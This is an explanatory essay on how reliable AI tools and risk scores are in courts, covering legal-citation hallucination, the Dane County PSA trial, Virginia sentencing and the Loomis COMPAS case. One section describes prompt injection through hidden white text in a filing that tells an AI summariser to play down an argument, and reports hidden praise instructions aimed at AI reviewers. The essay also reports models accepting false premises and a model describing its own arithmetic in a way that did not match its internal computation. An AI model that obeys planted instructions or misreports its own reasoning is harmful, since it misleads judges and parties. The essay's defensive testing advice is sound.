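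These figures count a citation as wrong only if the case doesn't exist or its name and reference don't match. A real case that doesn't support the argument counts as correct. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and often less famous ones, which take longer to check.

Products that search a legal database before answering should invent fewer cases, but they still make mistakes. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although companies had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. The 17% to 33% range is a share of answers, so it isn't comparable with the 6.57% figure, which is a share of citations. According to Williams, the range also includes answers that their sources did not support.

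A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking an AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might say that the state's courts are split and cite a real case, but wrongly describe that case as allowing the defence under certain conditions.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested whether commercial tools could both find and describe laws. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 states and compared the answers with a survey by government lawyers. Westlaw's AI survey tool was right 58% of the time, and the one from Lexis, a rival database, was right 64% of the time. Answering yes to every question would have been right half the time.

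Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the government's survey, but about half of its yes answers were wrong. The Lexis tool found only 29% of the laws, though its yes answers were more often right. A judge might discover Westlaw's mistakes by looking up the statutes it cited, but she would have no citations to check for the laws that Lexis missed.

A research tool called STARA did much better, at 83%. It also found laws that the government lawyers had missed, although teams of them spend more than six months on each survey. After correcting for these omissions, the researchers put STARA's accuracy at 92%. That figure is not a fair comparison with the commercial products, because some of the researchers had helped build STARA and the corrections focused on its apparent errors. But the result shows that a low score can partly reflect mistakes in the answer key.

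### Would the same question get the same answer tomorrow?

A judge also needs to know whether a system's answers depend on things that shouldn't matter. In Vardi and Sedoc's tests, some recommendations changed when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Afane and colleagues found that the Lexis tool's answer about a state sometimes depended on whether they asked about selected states or all 50, though its overall accuracy was about the same either way.

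The wording of a question can also reveal what the judge already thinks. Williams cites 2024 research that found language models tend to accept a false premise in a question instead of correcting it. If a judge asks, "Why is this motion too late?", a model may list reasons even if the lawyer filed it on time. The judge could instead ask whether the motion was on time, or ask for the best argument on each side. The research tested older models, so a court should repeat the tests on the product its judges use. It could ask about the same closed case several times, hinting at a different result each time, to see whether the answer changes.

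Updates can also make a thorough test out of date, because a new version may be worse at a particular task, as GPT-5.1 was at citations. A court should ask the supplier to announce updates. The court should rerun a fixed set of questions after each update, and also at regular intervals in case the supplier changes the system unannounced.

Some experiments have had more favourable results. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. In their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time on a question about which state's law applied.

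These results should reassure a judge who worries that a chatbot will be swayed by irrelevant sympathy. But the researchers supplied the relevant law and a short set of facts. In a real case, much of the work is finding the law and the decisive facts, and the research tools did badly at this. A model whose search misses the right rule will consistently apply the wrong one.

### Instructions hidden in a filing

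A judge who asks a language model to summarise a filing gives it text that one of the parties wrote. The software combines her request and the filing into a single sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from material to summarise. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

Suppose a lawyer adds a sentence in tiny white letters to the bottom of a page, instructing any AI system to describe the other side's argument about a missed deadline as minor. The judge sees a blank margin, but the software extracts all the text from the file, including the white letters. If the model follows the instruction, the judge's summary will contain one short line about the argument that should have decided the case, though every sentence in the summary could still be true.

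People have already tried this in academic peer review. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that some papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them.

A court can reduce the risk from hidden instructions by converting each page to an image and extracting only the text a person could see. That won't stop an instruction in ordinary print on page 280 of an exhibit, where a busy judge may never read it. Before adopting a product, a court should plant both hidden and visible instructions in copies of closed files and see whether the summaries change.

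### When checking costs as much as the work

Checking a system's output makes reliance on it safe if the check takes little effort and would reveal the errors that matter. If an AI tool suggests ten cases and a judge reads them all before using any, an invented case wastes a little of her time but doesn't harm the parties.

Software may be able to do some of this checking. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, created 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. Some were accurate, some contradicted the decision (for example, by changing "affirmed" to "reversed"), and some added something that was not in the decision. They gave seven language models each claim with the full text of the decision, and the best model was 97% accurate. The models had more difficulty detecting unsupported additions than contradictions.

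Those models were given the right document. Liu and colleagues tested a harder task, in which the software had to search for the cited cases itself. Their GPT-5 system found 84.4% of the errors they had planted in excerpts from legal briefs, but it needed about 15 steps per excerpt. It caught only about half of the wrong page numbers, partly because page numbering is hard to find outside paid databases.

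It also raised many false alarms. The researchers' figures imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, in a test where about a quarter of the citations contained an error. In a brief with fewer errors, an even larger share of the warnings would be false, for the same reason that a violence flag is usually wrong, and somebody would have to check each warning.

Omissions take much longer to find because, as Williams explains, nothing in a document shows what it leaves out. Suppose a language model summarises a 500-page record and gives 30 page references. At two minutes each, Avery can check in an hour whether the 30 statements are accurate. To find out whether the summary left out a witness who contradicted them, she would have to read the whole record, which would take more than eight hours at a page a minute.

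She could limit the tool to work she can check, such as building a timeline with page references or finding every mention of a witness, and read the key testimony herself. This saves less time than the summary seemed to.

Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem in large lawsuits, where software searches millions of documents for relevant ones. Williams reports that American courts have accepted these searches for more than a decade. The set of documents is fixed, so people can read a random sample and estimate how many relevant documents the software missed. A summary is harder to test because there is no agreed list of what it should contain.

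A court could make such a list from closed cases, using the facts that judges relied on in their rulings. It could then have the tool summarise the same records and count how often a summary left out one of those facts. An omission in one of every 50 records might be acceptable if a judge uses the summaries only to choose which motion to read first, because she will read every file anyway. The same rate would be much harder to accept at sentencing, where the missing fact could be a place on a treatment programme.

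## Do judges follow AI advice, and are their decisions better for it?

A county can test a risk tool thoroughly and still not know whether its judges make better decisions with it. The judges might ignore good predictions, follow bad ones, or already know what they could learn from the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore ask three questions about any tool: how accurate it is, whether it is more accurate than judges working alone, and whether judges decide better when they see its output.

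A favorable answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A tool can predict reoffending fairly well and still do worse than an experienced judge. A tool that predicts better than judges will change nothing if they disregard it. A tool less accurate than a judge could still help her if it catches the kind of mistake she tends to make.

### Why judges and algorithms are hard to compare

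If a judge detains a man before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court. Researchers can't safely infer this from released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have detained him for something the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo. This is called the selective labels problem, because judges' decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

Judges also weigh factors other than risk. Suppose Judge Avery gives a 19-year-old burglar probation despite his high risk score. She may have underestimated the risk, or she may have estimated it correctly and thought prison would be too harsh for someone his age. The records look the same in both cases, so a researcher who treats every lenient decision as a prediction of low risk will count some correct predictions as mistakes.

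Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which helps with the missing outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 60, and both see the same mix of people. Researchers can have an algorithm pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 80, whom it would detain. The other 60 were in fact released, so researchers can check court records for how many missed court. If 9 of them did and 12 of the strict judge's 60 did, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

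### A simulation that favours the algorithm

The best-known comparison, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), relied on this kind of random assignment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg's team chose pretrial cases in which the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so that other aims would matter less. They trained a machine-learning model on these cases and simulated the results if courts had followed it. Crime, which here mainly meant missed court dates, could have fallen by up to 24.7% without more people in jail, or the jailing rate could have fallen by up to 41.9% without more crime.

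The judges seemed to have most trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a 75% risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained more people, but they chose the additional people from the whole range of risk instead of detaining the riskiest first. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people facing a minor charge and to treat low-risk people facing a serious charge as dangerous.

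Another model, trained only to imitate the judges, also outperformed them. A plausible reason is that the model applied the judges' usual standards consistently, while a judge's decisions also reflect her tiredness or the defendant's manner.

These gains depend on courts following the model in every case, which no court has proposed, so the simulation doesn't show what judges would do with the model's advice. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Using an algorithm for the decisions where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Using it for every decision improved or worsened them, depending on how much weight one gives to avoiding crime relative to avoiding needless detention.

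### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence on what judges do with a score comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real hearings, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In these hearings, held soon after an arrest, a court commissioner (called a judge in most of the papers) decides whether to release the defendant on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail.

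In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every defendant but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation based on the county's policy. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family or criminal record.

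In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of its cases. They compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release on a signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
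| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA recommended bail, judge chose a signature | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature, judge chose bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

In the trial, showing judges the PSA raised their agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in eighteen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the PSA 70% of the time, but judges agreed with it 69.9% of the time when they couldn't see it, so most of this agreement did not come from following advice.

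To tell whether the changed decisions contained fewer mistakes, researchers have to consider two kinds. A judge can require bail from someone who would have caused no trouble without it, or release someone on a signature who then misses court or commits a crime. Researchers can't identify which people had to pay bail needlessly. However, because the trial was random, both groups should contain about the same proportion of harmless people. If judges who see the PSA release 50 more harmless people on a signature, they must have set needless bail for about 50 fewer.

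Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the PSA, a pretrial risk assessment, did not significantly change how often they made either kind of mistake. Judges required bail in about 25% of cases with or without the PSA, so it mostly changed which defendants had to pay.

### Would the PSA have done better alone?

If the court had followed the PSA, the results would probably have been worse. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of the cases, and many of the people for whom it recommended bail but the judges did not would have caused no trouble. The researchers had no outcome for people whom the PSA would have released on a signature but the judge did not. Only about one case in twelve was of this kind, so the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible results for the PSA. Even in the best case, following it would have led to more needless bail than the judges set.

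Whether to prefer the judges to the PSA still depends on how bad one thinks each mistake is. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that, if the aim is to prevent violent crime, judges do better than the PSA as long as a needless bail order counts as at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent offence. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below these thresholds the evidence is ambiguous, and it did not favour the PSA at any weighting.

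This doesn't necessarily contradict Kleinberg's simulation, because the two studies tested different things. His team built a model to choose whom to detain and simulated following its choices. The PSA is a simpler formula, and Dane County's own policy turned its scores into recommendations. The needless harshness may therefore come from the policy, which officials could change without changing the formula.

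The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between a signature and bail. It, too, set needless bail more often than the judges did. But this was one older model that was given a list of facts and none of the lawyers' arguments, so the result is weak evidence of how a newer model would do with the whole file.

### Why the trial found no benefit

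The results for the whole trial, published later in a summary of the final report by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, confirm that the scores influenced judges. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 45% were released on a signature if the judge saw the PSA and 58% if not. But across all defendants, showing judges the PSA didn't significantly change the share who committed a new offence before their case ended (28% with the PSA, 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or the measures of racial fairness.

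Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have predicted well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low ones. Or bail may have made little difference to how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after release on a signature but not if they had to pay bail, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the judge decided.

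A better tool might help if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, even a perfect prediction wouldn't help much, because the judge has no effective way to act on it, and text messages reminding people of their court date might do more.

Another weakness of the trial, which its design couldn't remove, is that the same judges decided cases with and without the PSA. A judge who had seen hundreds of printouts might have learned which facts earn points and applied that knowledge when there was no printout, which would make the two groups look more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases didn't influence later ones, and they limited their analysis to each defendant's first arrest to make this more plausible. That keeps one defendant's cases from affecting each other, but judges could still have learned from other defendants' cases.

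In December 2019, before the results were available, a Dane County manager announced in a memo that the court would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

Other studies look more favourable to risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies, which found that with the tools, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. But the reviewers thought that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts often adopt a tool along with other reforms, so comparing the years before and after can't separate their effects. The Dane County trial can isolate the effect of the tool, but it covers only one county and one tool.

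### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Offenders who scored below a cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it. The two groups were almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

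The tool's recommendation clearly influenced judges, but they often overrode it. Fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so the overall amount of incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the published version of their study (2024) likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. The scores' influence also seemed to decline over the years, which suggests that judges didn't find them very useful.

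Judges' treatment of young people explains much of this. Young defendants had high scores because of their age, but judges were often lenient with them for the same reason. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants became four percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

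These overrides were not necessarily mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies, including Kleinberg's, may have mistaken deliberate leniency for bad prediction and so overestimated what an algorithm could add. Their argument is strongest for sentencing. They expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers before trial too, but a pretrial judge who releases a risky teenager because of his age may be departing from what the law tells her to consider.

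Overriding the tool let judges correct for something it ignores, but other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. The study found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, but disparities did grow in the courts where it had the most influence.

### Which judges override well?

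In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether bail judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. When they did so, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers collected information that the algorithm didn't use, such as where defendants lived and whether there were aggravating circumstances. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were significantly less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this hardly predicted misconduct. The better judges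 also seemed to overreact less to striking events.

The sample was only 62 judges, so the better group had about six. But the result bears on the official view that a judge is responsible for advice because she could have rejected it, since most of these judges had that power but could not tell which advice was bad.

It also supports the argument that a judge should depart from a good prediction only because of a relevant fact that the prediction leaves out. A court could record each judge's overrides and show her what the people she released went on to do. This would reveal only her mistaken releases, but judges currently get no such feedback.

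In Dane County, by contrast, judges as a group did better than the PSA. The PSA may have been a weaker predictor than the algorithm in this study. Also, a judge who disagrees with a needlessly strict policy can improve on it without special insight into the defendant.

### Following advice for protection

A judge may follow a recommendation because it protects her if her decision turns out badly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This effect was separate from the effect of the risk prediction, so the judges were responding to more than information about risk. Albright thinks the recommendations may have made mistakes less damaging for the judges, because if a released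 defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the system recommended release.

Virginia's results for sex offenders fit this explanation. The state used their scores only to authorise longer sentences for high-risk offenders, but average sentences fell. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many judges confirmed that a mistaken release harms them more than a mistaken detention. A low score may have made it politically safer for them to be lenient.

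The same motive can make judges harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. The algorithm was no more accurate during those few weeks, so better evidence can't explain why judges followed it more often.

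### Do judges trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The best evidence of it would be people following wrong advice in cases they would have decided correctly on their own. A high rate of agreement with the machine doesn't prove it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available research doesn't show judges relying too much on risk scores. The effects were also modest in laboratory studies with members of the public. In one experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who saw the advice predicted better than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

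A judge who overrides a risk score may be following someone else's advice rather than their own judgment. In a 1975 study, bail judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

Prison staff in Catalonia seem to agree with their risk tool more often. All Catalan prisons use RisCanvi, which estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend after release. Staff can reject its result, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their own assessment seems to match it in the great majority of cases. In Dane County, most of the agreement would have occurred even without seeing the tool's result, but nobody appears to have established how much would in Catalonia.

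According to Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts, prison officials think well of it, and it tends to be more lenient than they are. If officials are stricter when they work alone but usually end up agreeing with the tool, it is probably changing some of their assessments. The tool may be right in those cases, so its influence isn't automation bias in itself.

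*El Estado algorítmico* ("The Algorithmic State") is more pessimistic, arguing that human oversight of such tools fails in practice because of automation bias. Its evidence comes from laws, technical assessments and official documents, which can show that staff have little reason or opportunity to disagree with a tool, but not what they would have decided without it.

Several things could explain why Catalan staff depart from their tool less than American judges do. RisCanvi is central to the process that leads to a parole request, while judges consider a PSA printout alongside a police report and the arguments of two lawyers. If staff supply some of the judgments that go into the assessment, the result will partly reflect what they already think. Prison staff also work for the department that introduced the tool, whereas judges are independent and may have aims that a score doesn't take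 into account, such as leniency towards the young. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other. The American election study somewhat supports the idea that pressure on the decision-maker matters, because the same judges followed the advice more when they had more to lose.

### Do warnings help?

Wisconsin's highest court requires COMPAS scores used at sentencing to come with written warnings about the tool's limits. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. American laypeople who had served on juries read about past defendants, saw a machine's prediction and decided whether to grant bail. The warnings changed their risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions.

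Trained judges might respond differently, but no reader can tell from a general warning which scores are wrong. A judge who takes the warning seriously can only give every score less weight, including the correct ones. Telling her that a tool has overestimated risk for defendants over 50 in her county would be more useful, because she would know which scores to doubt and that they may be too high.

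### From scores to drafted text

These studies tested scores and recommendations that fit on a page or two. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of judges who use language models in real cases, so there is no good estimate of how often judges accept a mistaken summary or draft.

The modest influence of risk scores on judges is weak evidence that AI drafts will also have little influence. A judge can ignore a score without creating extra work, but if she rejects a draft, she or her clerk has to write another one. A score also comes with the file, while a summary may be the only account of the file that she reads. In Dane County the judge always had the police officer's account and often heard from the lawyers, so she could check the score against other information.

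Mistakes in fluent text are also harder to notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Their answers averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The experienced judges who marked them warned that such text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Their task was to find mistakes, whereas a judge with forty motions to decide asks for a draft so that she can read less. Newer models may reason better, but a judge who finds fewer mistakes also has less reason to keep looking for them.

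But text can be easier to check than a COMPAS score, because a judge can look up the cases it cites and may already know the area of law, as Lord Justice Birss did.

The Esquel and Mississippi rulings show that unchecked text sometimes ends up in court decisions, but not how often, because nobody counts the drafts that judges read, corrected or threw away.

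## May a judge rely on a system that the defendant cannot examine?

In February 2013, police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis, who was driving a car used in a shooting. Prosecutors believed he had also driven it during the shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty only to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving the car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped three other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them.

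Judge Scott Horne then received a presentence report with a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools suggesting that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

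Loomis argued that using the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known ruling on whether a court may use a secret formula at sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in force without endorsing it.

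### Three claims about due process

Loomis said he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check it because Northpointe kept the formula's weights secret. The court answered that he could check what went into the formula. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as 12 earlier arrests, and he could have disputed any of the answers. He could also have argued that other facts showed the scores were wrong. And Horne had no information that Loomis lacked, because both had the same copy of the assessment.

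*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) discusses an irony that the law professor Brandon Garrett noticed in this answer. The court trusted judges to decide how much weight a score deserves, but a judge doesn't understand how COMPAS calculates it any better than the defence does. Giving both of them the same unexplained number treats them equally, but it doesn't help either of them test it.

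Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence, because a COMPAS score describes a group of similar people. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence. But it thought that a score used as one factor among several gave the judge more information about the individual, and it expected judges to disregard scores that didn't fit the defendant.

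Loomis's last claim was that COMPAS took his gender into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how it did so. Loomis said that being male counted as a risk factor, while the state said that the software compared men only with other men. The court held that using gender makes predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't proved that Horne relied on gender. It didn't consider whether using gender violated the separate constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis hadn't raised that claim.

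### A score may inform the sentence but not decide it

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

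These limits are hard to apply together. If a judge decides that supervision in the community would be unsafe, the usual alternative is prison, so a score that influences the decision about supervision also influences whether the defendant goes to prison.

Horne said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but he said so only after Loomis had challenged it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that Horne had given the score little or no weight. Nobody can test Horne's claim, and any judge can make the same one, so a rule against letting the score decide the sentence is difficult to enforce.

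Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. However, considering a score is pointless unless it can sometimes change a sentence, and when it does, the judge is relying on the score, at least in part.

### What the warnings leave out

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to list these limits and to give the judge five warnings:

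- The company has treated COMPAS as a trade secret to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
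- The developers intended COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted officials to update the list as new evidence appeared.

Each warning gives a judge a reason for doubt, but she couldn't learn from any of them whether Loomis's own score was too high, or by how much. To find out, she would need a local study or an expert who could examine the formula. Loomis called an expert, David Thompson, but he couldn't recalculate the score. He testified that the court didn't even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The warnings also may not make judges more cautious, since similar ones didn't change laypeople's bail decisions in the experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača.

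Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted sentencing judges to go further and discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Her own court would have found that difficult. She wrote that the justices repeatedly asked both sides at the hearing how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, but the majority refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool and gave no reason.

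### Glenn Rodríguez's wrong answer

The Wisconsin court's reply to the secrecy claim depends on defendants being able to correct the inputs. The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York, shows that this ability can achieve little. The parole board denied him parole in 2016 despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. In *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), an opinion article in The New York Times, the lawyer Rebecca Wexler attributes the denial to a high COMPAS score.

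Rodríguez discovered that one of the inputs was wrong. But he didn't know how much weight the formula gave it, so he couldn't explain what difference the error made or persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he went back to the board with the same score, argued for parole in spite of it, and won.

The hypothetical defendant Cole, whose record contained another woman's conviction and prison sentence, was in a better position because her score came from the PSA. Her lawyer could use the PSA's public table to show exactly how much the false entries had raised her score.

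Wexler's account doesn't prove that the right answer would have freed Rodríguez sooner. He won parole a year later with the same score, and New York's board also turned down people with low scores. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) sampled the board's interviews, and in 90% of them the board denied parole at least partly because of the original crime. But Rodríguez had no way to find out whether the mistake mattered. Staff could have changed the answer, run the software again and told him the result without revealing any weights.

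### When the formula is a trade secret

A defendant may be unable to test a system's advice because the system is secret, because he cannot understand it even though its workings are open to him, or because he does not know that the judge consulted it. These obstacles need different remedies. Publishing a formula, for example, does not help a defendant who never learns that the court used it.

Companies keep formulas secret to stop rivals from copying them, and without that protection they might invest less in new tools. Wexler replies in The New York Times that a defence lawyer isn't a rival. In civil lawsuits, courts often let the other side see trade secrets under a protective order, which restricts what that side can do with the information. She argues that criminal courts should do the same.

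Some courts have refused to let defendants examine the software used against them. Billy Ray Johnson received a life sentence in California after prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to analyse traces of DNA. His lawyer offered to sign a protective order so that an expert could review the program's source code. The developer said the code was a trade secret, and the court did not order its disclosure.

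According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe says that every agency using its tools already has full access to the risk variables, the logic and the scoring process. If so, the state can find out how the score works, but the man it wants to imprison can't. That is harder to defend than a secret the company keeps from everyone. One inexpensive remedy would be for a state to refuse to buy a tool unless the contract allowed it to show the formula to the defence. A patent would also make the formula public, while stopping rivals from using it, and Rudin and colleagues report that the company was trying to get one in 2020.

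The EU has gone further, in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that Austrian law generally denied people access to information about such assessments if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret.

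According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling bars countries from giving trade secrets automatic priority. The company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

The ruling also requires an explanation that lets the customer understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't follow it. It may be better to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is what Rodríguez needed to know.

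Defendants can't count on this right to an explanation. A defendant facing prison may have a less clear right to one than someone refused a €10 phone contract, because the right applies to automated decisions and separate rules govern criminal courts. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a score would count as an automated decision only if the judge drew strongly on it.

### Does the formula have to be readable?

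Disclosure achieves little if nobody can understand what the company discloses. An expert could study the billions of numbers inside a language model for a year without discovering why it called a particular witness unreliable.

Rudin and colleagues argue that courts don't need complicated models for risk scores, because even powerful machine-learning tools don't seem to predict reoffending better than very simple rules. Their example of a simple rule predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 19 or 20, is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. They don't recommend this rule, but they point out that anyone can criticise it, for example because it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record.

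A readable model also helps the judge. Suppose Judge Avery knows that a defendant has just started drug treatment, which the score leaves out. If she can see how many points he got for his age and his record, she can reasonably estimate how much the treatment should matter by comparison. If the formula is secret, she can't make that comparison. Rudin and colleagues say she must then either ignore the score or more or less follow it. If she follows it, her decision rests mostly on a formula that neither she nor the defendant understands.

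Others think that good test results matter more than a readable formula. The philosopher Alex John London argued this about medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, and they were right to, because they had evidence that it was effective. Durán's computational reliabilism, the view that a record of true outputs can justify belief, supports the same conclusion for software. An explanation can also give false comfort, because a formula that is easy to read may still predict badly.

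This argument is sound, but it wouldn't have justified relying on the score in *Loomis*. Nobody had finished testing COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, and its developers hadn't designed it for sentencing. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited studies from other states, which had reached different conclusions. A New York study found satisfactory accuracy, while a 2007 Californian report found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 report from the same state found it reliable, although COMPAS's violence scale fell below the usual standard. The court said it was in no position to evaluate this research. Horne therefore couldn't examine the formula or cite a local test of it.

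A risk score also differs from a pill because a defendant can't refuse it, whereas a patient can usually refuse a pill. If the pill doesn't help, the patient can tell her doctor, who can try something else, but a defendant wrongly imprisoned because of his score can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble.

### Can a language model explain its own answer?

A judge cannot reliably solve this problem by asking a language model for its reasons, because nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the process that produced the answer. The explanation will usually be clear and sensible, but the model writes it in the same way as any other text, by choosing likely words, and its developers trained it to give explanations that people find convincing.

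In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that one of the company's models gave an explanation of its arithmetic that did not match its internal calculations. They traced those calculations as the model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in school, including carrying the one.

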